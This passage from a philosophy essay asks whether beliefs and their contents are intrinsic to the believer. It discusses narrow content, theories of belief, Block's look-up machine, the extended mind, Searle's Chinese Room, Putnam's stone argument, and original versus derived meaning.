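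Chalmers suggests that mirror images are not exact duplicates, since a left glove does not fit a right hand. Jerzak is willing to suppose that left and right gloves are intrinsically alike, and that only a convention, perhaps involving a standard glove in a Paris vault, determines which is which. He argues that even then, the two thoughts would differ only in how they are oriented relative to that glove. This would be a very slight dependence on the outside world compared with how Oscar's thoughts are supposed to depend on water. These replies are reasonable, but according to the encyclopedia, the book contains other examples that they do not address.

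A deeper objection is to the assumption that we can point to individual thoughts and ask for the content of each. Jerzak cites Stalnaker's doubt that we can identify a belief apart from its content. If we attribute beliefs to a whole person to explain what they do, there may be no fact about which piece of the brain is the belief that Fine is human. Byrne also prefers to ask about people. The traditional question is whether *believing that snow is white* is an intrinsic state of the believer, and we can ask it without assuming that there are particular thoughts inside the head.

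The authors argue for their approach with a case of two duplicate brains, each with one belief in a red half and one in a blue half. In the first brain, the red belief has content P and the blue one has content Q. The second brain is near a baboon, which reverses the contents. Both people believe P and Q, so we find no difference if we compare only what each person believes, although the baboon has plainly affected the contents. Byrne answers that the difference would show up elsewhere. For example, removing the blue half of each brain would probably leave two duplicates who believed different things.

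Byrne thinks that asking about whole believers is worse for internalists, because they can no longer escape Mirror Man by saying that truth depends on the individual thought. In *Reply to Byrne*, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2021) still defend their framework as the better one for internalists. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they concede that Mirror Man would be no threat on one way of assigning contents to whole people. This matters for the component reading, which is a claim about believers. Any duplicate of Mirror Man would also have a matching pair of thoughts, and the case does not show that the two men would share no content.

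Sawyer (2020) is an externalist, but objects in *The nature of content* that the book fails to distinguish indexical thoughts from others, and that many of its arguments are therefore irrelevant to whether content is narrow. "That is human" does look like a thought with a gap for the world to fill, as "I am in room 250" does. But the book also has a version in which Mirror Man uses the name "Kit" on both sides, so Sawyer's objection needs an account of which thoughts have gaps. Jackson and Stoljar (2021), in *Reflections on Mirror Man*, distinguish five ways of interpreting the Mirror Man case and argue that it does not refute internalism on any of them.

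Other internalists accept the case but change the definition of "narrow". Mirror Man has two separate experiences, however similar they are. Perhaps one thought means that the cause of *this* experience is human, and the other means that the cause of *that* experience is human. Chalmers proposed something like this, and Bourget and Mendelovici (2021) defend it at length in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*. They point out that nothing is more internal than a particular experience, and that the dispute with externalists was about whether content depends on the environment.

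Bourget and Mendelovici also reject the charge that narrow assignments are too easy to construct. Internalists claim that people really *represent* the contents assigned to them, and nobody thinks that every one of our thoughts represents that 2 + 2 = 4. This is a fair reply, but it assumes we already understand what it is to represent something, and it leaves open which narrow content Oscar's belief has.

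Allowing particular experiences to determine content also creates a problem. Oscar's experience and Twin Oscar's are exactly alike, but they are two experiences. If each man's thought is partly about his own, the contents need not be the same. Chalmers accepts that duplicates would then not have to share all their contents, and considers the view "internalist enough to be interesting". It may well be, but it does not give us a content that duplicates *always* share.

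The alternative was to let the truth of a content depend on the individual thought. Speaks (2021), in *Galacticism, thought-relativism, quasi-internalism*, explores how internalists might develop both options. He argues that the second gives the right results about what we can know by reason alone only if it turns into the first. If he is right, internalists who follow Chalmers have to give up either the claim about duplicates or some of the uses they had for narrow content.

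### Degrees of narrowness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that narrowness may come in degrees, which would preserve much of the idea of narrow content without requiring a perfect example. One content is narrower than another if we have to imagine a stranger situation to find a duplicate who lacks it.

Suppose Anna sees an apple. She would be in the same inner state if someone had cut away everything but the side facing her, so "seeing the front of an apple" describes that state more narrowly than "seeing an apple" does. That description still isn't completely narrow, because she could be in the same state if the object were made of wax. Similarly, Oscar believes that water is wet, and also that the colourless liquid called "water" is wet. Twin Oscar lacks the first belief but has the second. A duplicate could lack the second belief too, but that takes a stranger case, such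 as a planet where "liquid" means a fine powder.

The encyclopedia compares this to flatness. No real table is perfectly flat, but some are flatter than others, and it is useful to know which. A psychologist who studies people on Earth can ignore Twin Earth and treat the belief that water is wet as narrow enough. This would explain why ordinary belief reports work so well even though most of them may depend on the believer's surroundings.

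For the component reading, though, a shared content would have to be completely narrow. A few beliefs, such as the belief that something exists, may have contents that narrow. For beliefs about water or arthritis, it is not clear that the series of narrower contents ever ends.

An intrinsic *state* is much easier to find, and externalists can grant the basis reading. Oscar's state also leads him to reason from "it is raining" to "the washing will get wet", and Twin Oscar's state leads Twin Oscar through the same steps. Someone who counts this role in reasoning as part of believing can keep the component reading without any narrow content, but must then defend the claim that a belief consists partly in what goes on inside the believer.

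## Must something particular go on inside a believer?

Oscar's way of reasoning is part of his believing only if having a belief consists partly in how the believer works inside. Philosophers disagree about whether it does, and an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps to compare their views. An alien called Rudolfo settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. All his actual and potential behaviour is normal by human standards. It seems natural to say he believes that income tax returns are normally due on April 15, though we know almost nothing about what goes on inside his head. What would we have to find there for him to have this belief?

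### What would we have to find in Rudolfo?

*Representationalists* hold that believing something usually involves having a representation with that content in one's head or mind. On Fodor's version, the representation is a sentence in an inner "language of thought". The encyclopedia compares this to a spreadsheet. When someone types 4 into a cell, the computer records the entry as a sentence in its machine language, and it may then follow a rule to display 8 in the next column. Similarly, to believe that returns are due on April 15, Rudolfo would need an inner sentence with that meaning. He would also have to use it as a belief rather than, say, a wish, which means it would have to be available when he drew conclusions and planned how to get what he wanted. Philosophers describe such a sentence metaphorically as being in the "belief box".

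Fodor argues that beliefs involve inner sentences, because people who can believe one thing can usually believe others with the same parts. Someone who can believe that dogs are dull and cats are splendid can also believe that dogs are splendid and cats are dull. This is easy to explain if beliefs have parts we can rearrange, as sentences do. But maps have such parts too, and some representationalists think beliefs are more like maps. If you move a mountain on a map, its distance from the coast changes automatically, whereas someone with a list of sentences has to work out each consequence. Inconsistent beliefs are easier to explain if beliefs are like sentences, since it is hard to see how a single map could be inconsistent.

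Fred Dretske starts from much simpler organisms. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide the bacteria downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. According to Dretske, an organism represents that something is so if it has a part whose function is to enter a certain state only when that thing is so, and the part is in that state. He doesn't think the bacteria have beliefs, because believing requires a set of such systems, which the organism acquires partly through learning and uses to guide its behaviour.

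On this view, a part's function can depend on its history, so opening Rudolfo up would not be enough to tell us whether he had beliefs. If lightning had assembled him a minute ago, as in the story of Swampman, he would have had no chance to learn anything, so his parts would not yet have the right functions. Dretske therefore requires something inside the believer, but an exact duplicate of the believer could lack it.

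All representationalists have to explain beliefs that people don't seem to store. You believe that there are fewer than 9 planets, fewer than 10 and so on, but you surely don't have a separate representation for each number. The usual answer is that you store the belief that there are eight planets and believe the rest *implicitly*, because you can quickly derive them. A harder case is a chess computer that almost always brings its queen out early because of many separate strategies, although nothing in its program represents that goal or quickly implies it. A person might similarly act as though it were best to settle disputes early, without representing this anywhere. If representationalists say that the person believes it anyway, it becomes unclear why they think belief requires representations at all.

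Fodor holds both that a state must play a certain causal role to be a belief and that beliefs are sentences in the brain. Stich, in *A Content Theory of Belief*, separates these claims. He finds the first in our everyday thinking about minds. We also ordinarily assume that beliefs have parts that can recur in other beliefs and desires. The concept of water, for example, is part of both the belief that Lake Michigan contains water and the desire for a glass of water. But Stich sees nothing in everyday thinking to suggest that beliefs are sentences.

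*Functionalists* require only the causal role. Rudolfo would need a state that typically results from reading the tax rules and typically leads him to say "April 15" when asked about the deadline. The state would also have to combine with his desire to keep his clients out of trouble to make him intend to file their returns by then. It would not matter what the state was made of, but functionalists still make a claim about what goes on inside Rudolfo, since he must have some state that does all this. Many representationalists, including Fodor, are also functionalists.

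*Dispositionalists* hold that Rudolfo's internal structure matters only because it makes him apt to act and react in certain ways. Traditional versions count only outward dispositions. For example, he would agree that returns are due on April 15, and he would act surprised if he found out that they were due in June. One objection is that some people hide their beliefs, as a Muscovite in 1937 might have done if he thought that Stalin's purges were wrong. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, includes dispositions to have conscious experiences and to make inferences. On an account of this kind, the Muscovite's private disapproval counts too. Rudolfo would have to be disposed to *feel* surprised as well as act surprised, but the mechanism that produced the feeling would not matter.

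Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, objects that representationalists commit to too much about how the mind is organised. In an earlier blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he wrote that he would abandon his view if scientists could identify the structure you have when you believe your daughter is at school. That is a high standard, and representationalists can reply that stored representations may be the best explanation of how people remember and reason, even if nobody can yet identify one.

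Dennett's *interpretationism* requires the least to be going on inside Rudolfo. Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. We can predict a diver's path through the air from the laws of physics, and a jogger's rising pulse on a hill from what the heart is for. But we usually can't predict that Heddy will board up her windows and buy supplies without assuming that she believes a hurricane may be coming and wants to be safe. Dennett calls this third method taking the *intentional stance*. On his view, a system has beliefs if its behaviour is complex and hard to predict in the first two ways but fairly easy to predict in the third. Rudolfo clearly qualifies, and Dennett accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess computer would too.

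### Block's look-up machine

If Dennett's account is correct, Rudolfo's behaviour gives him beliefs, whatever process produces it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes an imaginary machine meant to refute a similar view about intelligence, which he takes to be roughly the possession of thought or reason. The view developed from the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block first improves the view by removing the judge, because even simple programs can fool people. He also defines intelligence as a capacity, so that people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid still count as intelligent. On the improved view, being intelligent means having the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks.

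The machine works as follows:

1. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour. The number is enormous but finite, because there are only finitely many strings of letters that someone can type in that time.
2. They keep the conversations in which every second sentence is a sensible reply, perhaps the one Block's Aunt Bertha would give, and record them on tape.
3. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that start with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence.
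4. When the judge types another sentence, the machine finds the conversations that start with all three sentences so far, picks one and prints the fourth, and so on.

The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares it to someone who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who might seem like a genius until you found out how he did it.

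One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers an estimate of 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence *is*. This seems right, but behaviour is still good evidence of intelligence. Since a table of this size is impossible in practice, someone who talks sensibly for years is almost certainly not using one.

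*Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the fault in Block's machine lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in the process that produces it. But Block also imagines a robot whose lookup table covers all its possible sensory inputs and movements, so it could act as a person would in any situation. For the objection to apply to this robot, there would have to be something wrong with its behaviour too.

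Suppose Rudolfo is such a robot. He says "April 15" when someone asks about the deadline, and in late March he tells a client to hurry. These responses come from different entries in the table. If the programmers had written "June 15" in the entry for the deadline question, he would still have told the client to hurry. When a person has a belief about the deadline, we expect a single state to contribute to both responses. Rudolfo has no such state, which is a good reason to deny that he believes anything about the deadline. Dennett could insist that the pattern in his behaviour is enough for belief, but the table makes that much harder to accept.

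Block's argument does not require believers to be like us inside. He imagines Martians who act like us although their minds work very differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent. He rules out at least one kind of internal process but leaves many others open, so Rudolfo could work very strangely inside and still have beliefs.

The argument also doesn't show that a property must be intrinsic to matter for belief. The table is as intrinsic to the machine as a brain is to a person, and an exact duplicate of the machine would have the same table. The machine lacks the right way of producing its replies. An internalist might answer that duplicates also share a way of working. That is often true, but it depends on where the process takes place and what we include in it.

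### Roles inside a larger system

Suppose Rudolfo has two inner sentences with the same intrinsic properties, both meaning "My tax return is in the post". One is in his belief box and makes him relax, while the other is in his desire box and makes him look for a stamp. One is a belief and the other a desire because they play different roles in Rudolfo, so being a belief is extrinsic to the sentence. But *having a sentence that works as a belief* can still be intrinsic to Rudolfo, just as containing a working gear is intrinsic to a clock, because a duplicate of him would have the same sentences in the same boxes.

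A role is intrinsic to Rudolfo, though, only if it includes nothing outside him. Farkas takes functional states to supervene on the state of the body, so on this view functionalism is false if duplicates can have different beliefs. But some functionalists include more in the role, and might say, for example, that red shirts typically cause the belief that there is a red shirt. Rudolfo's tendency to enter a certain state when red light reaches his eyes could be intrinsic to him, but whether that light usually comes from shirts depends on where he lives. A functionalist who includes such facts, or facts about Rudolfo's past, can agree that duplicates may have different beliefs, but must accept that the role is not intrinsic to the believer.

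A demand for a certain kind of process is therefore different from a demand for an intrinsic property. We can see this by applying the theories to two versions of Rudolfo, one with a look-up table inside and one with an ordinary inside that lightning put together a minute ago:

| Theory | Does Rudolfo have beliefs if he has a look-up table? | Does he have beliefs if lightning made him? |
|---|---|---|
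| Fodor's inner sentences | No, because nothing in the table is used as a belief | He has sentences in the right role, but their content may depend on his history |
| Dretske's indicators | No, because he has not learned to track anything | Not yet, for the same reason |
| Functionalism, if roles stay inside the skin | No, because no state plays the right role | Yes |
| Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism | Not if he lacks the right feelings and inferences | Yes, if his dispositions are enough |
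| Dennett's interpretationism | Yes, if his behaviour fits the pattern | Yes |

### Otto's notebook

It also matters whose process it is. Block mentions a two-way radio that gives sensible replies because an intelligent person is speaking at the other end. The right kind of process is taking place, but it belongs to the person, not the radio. Most people would say a process belongs to a thinker only if it takes place inside the thinker's skin, but Clark and Chalmers (1998) disagree in *The extended mind*.

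Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the mind, but only about 300 with a button, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not just to move it into place. If an implant in a player's brain did the same job, we would count it as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should treat the button the same way, because being outside the head is not in itself a relevant difference.

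Clark and Chalmers then apply this to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed this before he looked it up, because his notebook serves the same function as Inga's memory.

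They identify four features of the case that make this plausible:

- Otto always has the notebook with him and rarely acts without it when it would be relevant.
- He can get the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception. Requiring it would also make having a belief depend partly on the past.

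If the notebook counts as part of Otto's memory, two people who are physically identical from the skin inwards can have different beliefs. Twin Otto is just like Otto, except that he once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. Before either man looks up the address, Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street and Twin Otto believes that it is on 51st. Unlike Oscar and his twin, they will also walk to different places, because the difference in their surroundings affects what they do now.

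Clark and Chalmers argue that having to look at his notebook doesn't make Otto importantly different from Inga. They compare him to the Terminator, a film robot that recalls information by having it displayed in its visual field. This seems an odd way to remember something, but it is still remembering. Otto also can't read his notebook in the shower, but they point out that Inga can't use her memory when she is asleep, and we don't say that she loses her beliefs every night.

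In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, a chapter of Menary's *The Extended Mind* (2010), Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that being connected to a cognitive process does not make something part of it. The heart pumps blood to the kidneys, but that does not make it part of the process of filtering blood. They are right, and this is a good reply to anyone who argues from the connection alone. But Clark and Chalmers also rely on what the notebook does. Otto's walk also depends on the pavement, but they do not count the pavement as part of his mind, because it does not store information that he uses the way Inga uses her memories.

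Adams and Aizawa also hold that the notebook's words have only *derived* meaning, which comes from the people who use them, whereas thoughts have *original* meaning of their own. They also doubt that a single science could usefully cover both human memory and notebooks. People who learn a list, for example, tend to remember the first and last items best, but a notebook preserves every item equally well.

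If Rudolfo remembered every item on a list equally well, we would hardly conclude that he had no memory. But it is hard to describe the role of memory broadly enough to include him without also including Otto's notebook. Adams and Aizawa could reply that "memory" names whatever psychologists find in humans, and that Rudolfo has something else. But then we could not say that he had beliefs like ours just because he had states that played the same role. Clark and Chalmers think the broader notion of belief is more useful in explanation, and it does seem more useful for explaining why Otto and Inga walk to 53rd Street.

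In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler raises different objections. Otto walks to 53rd Street only because reading the notebook gives him an occurrent belief. If Twin Otto misread "51st" as "53rd", he would walk there too, so once we know the occurrent belief, we don't seem to need the notebook to explain the behaviour. Gertler also imagines that Otto shares the notebook with his twin brother Ingo, who trusts it just as much. The two men would then share a single belief, and neither would have any special access to it.

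Gertler recognises that the first objection also applies to Inga's memory, which likewise affects what she does by giving her occurrent beliefs. Gertler therefore holds that only occurrent states are strictly mental. This is consistent, but it means that Eve's belief that birds are cute is not strictly part of her mind while she is asleep. Anyone who thinks standing beliefs are as real as occurrent ones has to find another way to exclude the notebook.

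### Where does the believer end?

Clark and Chalmers go further and say that Otto himself is an extended system, made up of his body and his notebook. If so, Twin Otto is not a duplicate of Otto, because their notebooks differ. As Gertler notes, the extended mind view is therefore compatible with internalism about content, and Chalmers accepts both. Otto's belief can be extrinsic to his body but intrinsic to the larger system. Lewis's definition of duplicates doesn't determine whether Otto is his body or that larger system.

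We could simply decide that believers end at their skin, but Farkas compares this to deciding that they include their neckties. Suppose we required Oscar and Twin Oscar to wear identical neckties, and then argued that their bodies and neckties together don't determine what they think. The argument might be sound, but the neckties would be irrelevant to why it worked. Farkas thinks the skin is irrelevant too, because the bacterium in her meningitis case raises the same issue as the chemistry of water.

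Gertler considers several ways to draw the boundary between what is internal to a thinker and what is external, and finds a problem with each. If the boundary is the skin, the meningitis case does not threaten internalism, although Twin Earth does. Farkas instead draws the boundary by how things appear to the thinker. Gertler objects that on that definition externalists must deny that people have special access to their own thoughts, when most externalists accept that they do. A more neutral proposal is that a property is intrinsic to a thinker if having it does not require the existence of any concrete thing wholly distinct from the thinker. This may be correct, but we can't apply it to Otto until we know whether his notebook is distinct from him.

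Gertler concludes that "intrinsic to the thinker" has no single meaning in this debate, and that we should either settle where a thinker's boundaries lie or ask more specific questions. In an earlier paper, *Content externalism and the epistemic conception of the self* (2007), she found it plausible that the self's boundary depends on what a person can know in a special way. She argued that someone who accepts this should either reject content externalism or allow that the mind extends into the world.

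The choice of boundary determines whether Otto's belief about the museum is intrinsic to him, and a similar question arises for software agents that store notes in files. But Oscar's belief about water is supposed to depend on the chemistry of the lakes and rivers around him, and counting a notebook as part of Oscar would not make the lakes and rivers part of him.

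## Must a belief have its meaning independently of observers?

Adams and Aizawa refused to count Otto's notebook as part of his mind partly because ink marks mean something only when people use them to mean it. They thought beliefs must be different. Sydney's belief that there is beer in the fridge does not seem to need a reader to be about beer.

Philosophers often express this by saying that beliefs have their meaning *intrinsically*. John Searle, who did much to popularise this usage, meant that the meaning does not come from anyone's use or interpretation. This is different from the requirement about duplicates, though it sounds similar. Such meaning is also called *original*, which is a less confusing name.

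### Signs, thoughts and the Chinese Room

If Anna believes that the shop shuts at five, her belief has original meaning. The sign on the shop door has derived meaning, because "Closes at 5" would be only a pattern of paint if nobody used those shapes to express thoughts. Searle also recognises a metaphorical case, which he calls "as if", such as when we say that a river is trying to reach the sea, though it has no goal.

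The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Searle as grounding the meaning of language in the more basic meaning of states of the mind and brain. Something like this seems hard to avoid, because if every state got its meaning from someone's thoughts about it, those thoughts would need further thoughts to give them meaning, and so on without end. This is a good reason to believe that some states have original meaning, but it doesn't show which ones.

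Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagines himself in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules, and passes back other characters, which are excellent answers to the questions. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that syntax, the handling of symbols by their form, does not guarantee semantics, or meaning.

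In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers replies that the room contains two systems. One is Searle's brain, and the other consists of the marks on paper, which affect one another in a complicated way with Searle's help. The second system might have a mind of its own, just as one computer can run two programs. If so, Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether anything in the room understands it. But unless we already accept that the right organisation is enough for a mind, Chalmers's reply gives us no reason to think that the second system understands Chinese.

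### The wall that runs a word processor

Searle's Chinese Room argument took for granted that computers manipulate symbols, but by 1990 he no longer accepted this. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he argues that nothing is a computer just because of its physics. An engineer may decide that 4 volts counts as 1 and 7 volts as 0, but could equally have chosen the reverse, or used water pipes. Searle contrasts computers with carburettors, which can be brass or steel but have to produce a certain physical effect. Nobody thinks pigeons could produce that effect, but one cognitive scientist has suggested that pigeons trained to peck in the right way could carry out a computation.

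Searle infers that a physical state is a symbol only if someone treats it as one. He also thinks that almost anything is a computer on the standard definition. On that definition, he argues, the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because the movements of some of its molecules have the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

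This would be a problem for Fodor, who held that beliefs are sentences in the head. If something is a sentence only when someone uses it as one, nobody could discover that Rudolfo's brain had contained sentences all along. Unlike a computer from a shop, his brain has no user. Searle accuses cognitive scientists of tacitly assuming that a little person inside the head reads the symbols.

### Putnam's stone

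Searle doesn't say which molecules in the wall would match WordStar. In 1988, Putnam had published a method for finding such matches. It applies to *finite automata*, abstract machines that have a limited number of states and follow rules for moving between them. If the automaton takes no input, each state has only one possible successor. For example, a simple traffic light goes from green to amber to red and back to green.

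Roughly, an object *implements* an automaton if we can match the object's physical states to the automaton's states so that the physical changes mirror the rules. Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton without input. To show that a stone implements the traffic light, we proceed as follows:

1. Choose a period, such as 12:00 to 12:06, and divide it into minutes.
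2. Collect all the exact physical conditions that the stone passes through in the first minute, and call this collection s1. Do the same for the other minutes, to get s2 to s6. Putnam argues that the stone is never in exactly the same condition twice, because the gravity and radiation that reach it keep changing. The collections therefore do not overlap.
3. Define three broader states by joining these collections with "or". The stone is in state G if it is in s1 or s4, in state A if it is in s2 or s5, and in state R if it is in s3 or s6.
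4. Match G to green, A to amber and R to red.

| Minute starting at | Collection | Broader state | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | G | Green |
| 12:01 | s2 | A | Amber |
| 12:02 | s3 | R | Red |
| 12:03 | s4 | G | Green |
| 12:04 | s5 | A | Amber |
| 12:05 | s6 | R | Red |

The stone has gone through the traffic light's cycle twice. We could have used any other object, and any other automaton that takes no input, with any number of states.

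If having a mind is just a matter of implementing the right automaton, it seems to follow that stones have minds. Putnam concluded that computational functionalism is no basis for a theory of mind. He claimed less about automata with inputs and outputs, since a stone doesn't respond to questions. But he argued that anything with the right outward behaviour implements every automaton that would produce that behaviour. Functionalism would then be no different from behaviourism, and there would be as much reason to attribute beliefs to Block's look-up machine as to a person.

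### Changes that did not happen

State G looks suspiciously artificial, rather like the disjunctive properties that Langton and Lewis had to exclude from their definition of "intrinsic". Chalmers doesn't rely on this complaint, because he doubts there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule out State G. He objects instead that the stone merely *happens* to go through the right sequence.

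A working traffic light would still have turned amber if a lorry had driven past at 12:01, but if someone had kicked the stone into a pond at that moment, it would have entered a state that is in none of our collections. Putnam argued that the stone's state in one minute determines its state in the next, but he assumed that we also know everything that will act on the stone during the next minute. Chalmers replies that we can't use this information, because using it would amount to assuming the result.

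The traffic light may also have states it did not enter during those six minutes. Suppose it flashes when there is a fault and then turns red. If no fault occurred in that time, nothing in the stone corresponds to flashing. Putnam matched the stone only to the *trace* of one run, the series of states the light actually went through. A videotape of someone's life also goes through a series of states, but that doesn't give the tape a mind. Chalmers therefore requires that, for *every* change the rules allow, the object would make the matching change if it were in the matching state.

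Many objects can meet even this condition. Suppose a stone contains a "clock", a part that runs through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a "dial", a part that stays in whatever position it is put. A mark on the stone could serve as the dial. We match the clock's states to green, amber, red and so on when the dial is in position 1, and to flashing, red, green and so on when it is in position 2. Under this matching, the stone would make all the right changes, even in situations that never occur.

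Chalmers concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind. They can only run through a fixed series of states, whereas what a person does next depends on what happens to them. If we give the traffic light a button that pedestrians can press to make it turn red, the stone no longer implements it, because pressing the button does not affect the clock in the stone.

Adding inputs does not fully solve the problem. Suppose one device prints 0 whatever number you type, and another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If we add to the first device a dial and a record of every input it has received, we can match each possible record to the state the second device would have reached after the same inputs. By the definition so far, the first device is now testing for prime numbers, although it does no arithmetic.

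To exclude such cases, Chalmers turns to automata with structured states. Each state is a list of values for separate parts, and the rules specify how each part's next value depends on the values of the others. An object implements such an automaton only if it has a distinct physical region for each part, and the regions would affect one another as the rules specify for every possible combination of values. The trick with the record now works only if every part records the values of all the parts at every step. With three parts, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times as long, which is more than any wall could store.

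### How much triviality remains?

Everything still implements an automaton with only one state, and anything with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without input. An imaginary object large enough to store all those records would also pass the test for structured automata. Chalmers thinks it should not count, but admits he has no exact condition to exclude it.

A single object can also implement several complicated automata at once. Chalmers accepts that a computer running two sufficiently advanced programs might have two minds. Shagrir thinks such cases undermine the claim that implementing the right automaton is enough to have a mind.

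Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, on which every ordinary object implements the trace of a particular run over a limited period. This matters if a mind requires only such a trace. It is puzzling how changes that never happen could affect what someone consciously feels now, but Eve's standing belief that birds are cute is largely a matter of what she would think or say if the subject came up. Even if a stone matched everything that happened in Eve's brain one afternoon, nothing in it would correspond to the answers she would have given to questions nobody asked.

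Searle expected a tighter definition of computation to exclude the wall, but he thought symbols would still depend on observers. *Searle's Argument*, a teaching page, presents his conclusion as following from the claim that we can view anything as a computer. If that were his only reason, Chalmers would have refuted him. But Searle also compares computers to chairs. We might find natural objects shaped like chairs, but they would not function as chairs until someone used them that way.

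Implementing an automaton, in Chalmers's sense, is more like having the shape of a chair. Observers can choose which automaton to mention in describing a brain, but their choice doesn't determine which automata the brain implements. Searle can reserve "computation" for cases with a user, but that is a decision about how to use the word. In The New York Review of Books, he accepted that someone might yet give a clear sense to the question of whether brains are intrinsically computers, and Chalmers seems to have done so.

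We cannot tell from this what the states *mean*. A washing machine that goes from washing to rinsing to spinning and back again has the same structure as the traffic light. Similarly, Rudolfo's brain might implement a complicated automaton whether or not anybody described it that way, but that would not by itself explain why some of its states were about tax.

### Are human thoughts any different from signs?

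Most people who disagree with Searle about machines argue that a computer's states can have original meaning too. As Nanay (2006) observes, Dennett took the more surprising approach of arguing that human thoughts have only derived meaning.

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), Dennett describes the coin detector in an American drinks machine. It enters a state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter, and sometimes when someone inserts a worthless metal disc. Q means "quarter", and entering Q for a disc counts as a mistake, only because the makers and owners want the machine to detect quarters. If the owner of a drinks business in Panama chooses the same machine to detect quarter-balboas, which have the same size, weight and metal, Q comes to mean "quarter-balboa" there. Entering Q for an American quarter then counts as a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

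Fodor and Searle would agree with all this, because they think a machine's states have only derived meaning. Dennett then asks you to imagine that you want to live until 2401. You design a robot to carry and protect your sleeping body for four centuries. You can't foresee what the robot will face, so you build it to make its own plans, learn from its mistakes and form alliances with other robots. It may even adopt projects you would have hated. If no artefact can have original meaning, this robot's plans mean something only because of your purposes.

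According to Dennett, we are in the same position as the robot. Natural selection built our bodies to preserve our genes, much as you built the robot to preserve your body. If the robot's meanings are derived, so are ours. On his view, the meaning of a shopping list you only remember is just as derived as the meaning of one you write down.

But natural selection does not give our thoughts meaning in the way a writer gives meaning to a shopping list. The word "milk" on the list is about milk because the writer and other people use it to express thoughts about milk. Natural selection has no thoughts, and Dennett himself says that it has no foresight and represents nothing. It can explain how our thoughts came to have meaning without their borrowing that meaning from it. Similarly, natural selection explains why hearts pump blood, but a heart does not need anyone to treat it as a pump in order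 to be one.

Dennett could still say that the robot's states and the human's either both have original meaning or both lack it, and here his argument is stronger. If learning and successful action can give our states original meaning, it is hard to see why they couldn't do the same for the robot's states just because it had a designer. Searle needs some other reason to deny that the robot's states can get original meaning this way.

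### Meaning from function and history

Dretske tried to explain how a state could have meaning without an interpreter. A doorbell normally indicates that someone is pressing the button. When a short circuit makes the bell ring, the ring doesn't indicate this, but we can say it *misrepresents* the situation, because the bell is supposed to ring only when someone presses the button. Representation therefore depends on function, or what a thing is supposed to do. The doorbell's meaning is derived because we assign its function, so Dretske needed functions that nobody assigns.

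The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* reports that, in Dretske's later work, an experience gets its indicating function from evolution and a thought gets its function from learning. Dretske told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original meaning by learning, but could not have it when first made. Fodor objected that there is no sharp moment at which the learning period ends and mistakes become possible. Dennett added that if learning can give a state a function during one animal's life, natural selection should be able to do the same for innate states over many generations.

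Ruth Millikan relies on *proper functions*. A heart's proper function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because hearts survived and spread by pumping blood. A state in a frog's brain makes the frog snap at small, dark moving things. On Millikan's approach, the state represents food, since snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food to catch. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet, it has made a mistake, whether or not anyone is observing it.

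Dennett, who largely agrees with Millikan, thinks that functions leave some questions about meaning without an answer. We could say that the frog's state means "fly", or that it means "dark moving spot" and that the mistake comes later, when the frog treats the spot as food. If both interpretations fit everything we know about how frogs evolved and live, he denies that any deeper fact makes one of them right. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants every thought to have a definite meaning. But it does not make meaning depend on observers, because the facts that limit the possible interpretations are facts about frogs.

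Searle raised a more basic objection in 1995, that functions are themselves relative to observers. On his view, we discover that hearts pump blood, but we call this their function only because we value survival. Followers of Millikan can answer that by "function" they mean the effect that explains why hearts spread, which is a fact about the past and would be true even if nobody valued survival. Searle may still deny that such a fact is enough for real meaning, but he can't object that somebody assigned it.

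### Independent of observers but not intrinsic

Meaning that comes from history is not intrinsic in Lewis's sense, since Swampman would lack it. Yet on Dretske's and Millikan's accounts it does not depend on anyone's interpretation. This may sound contradictory, but many ordinary properties are like that:

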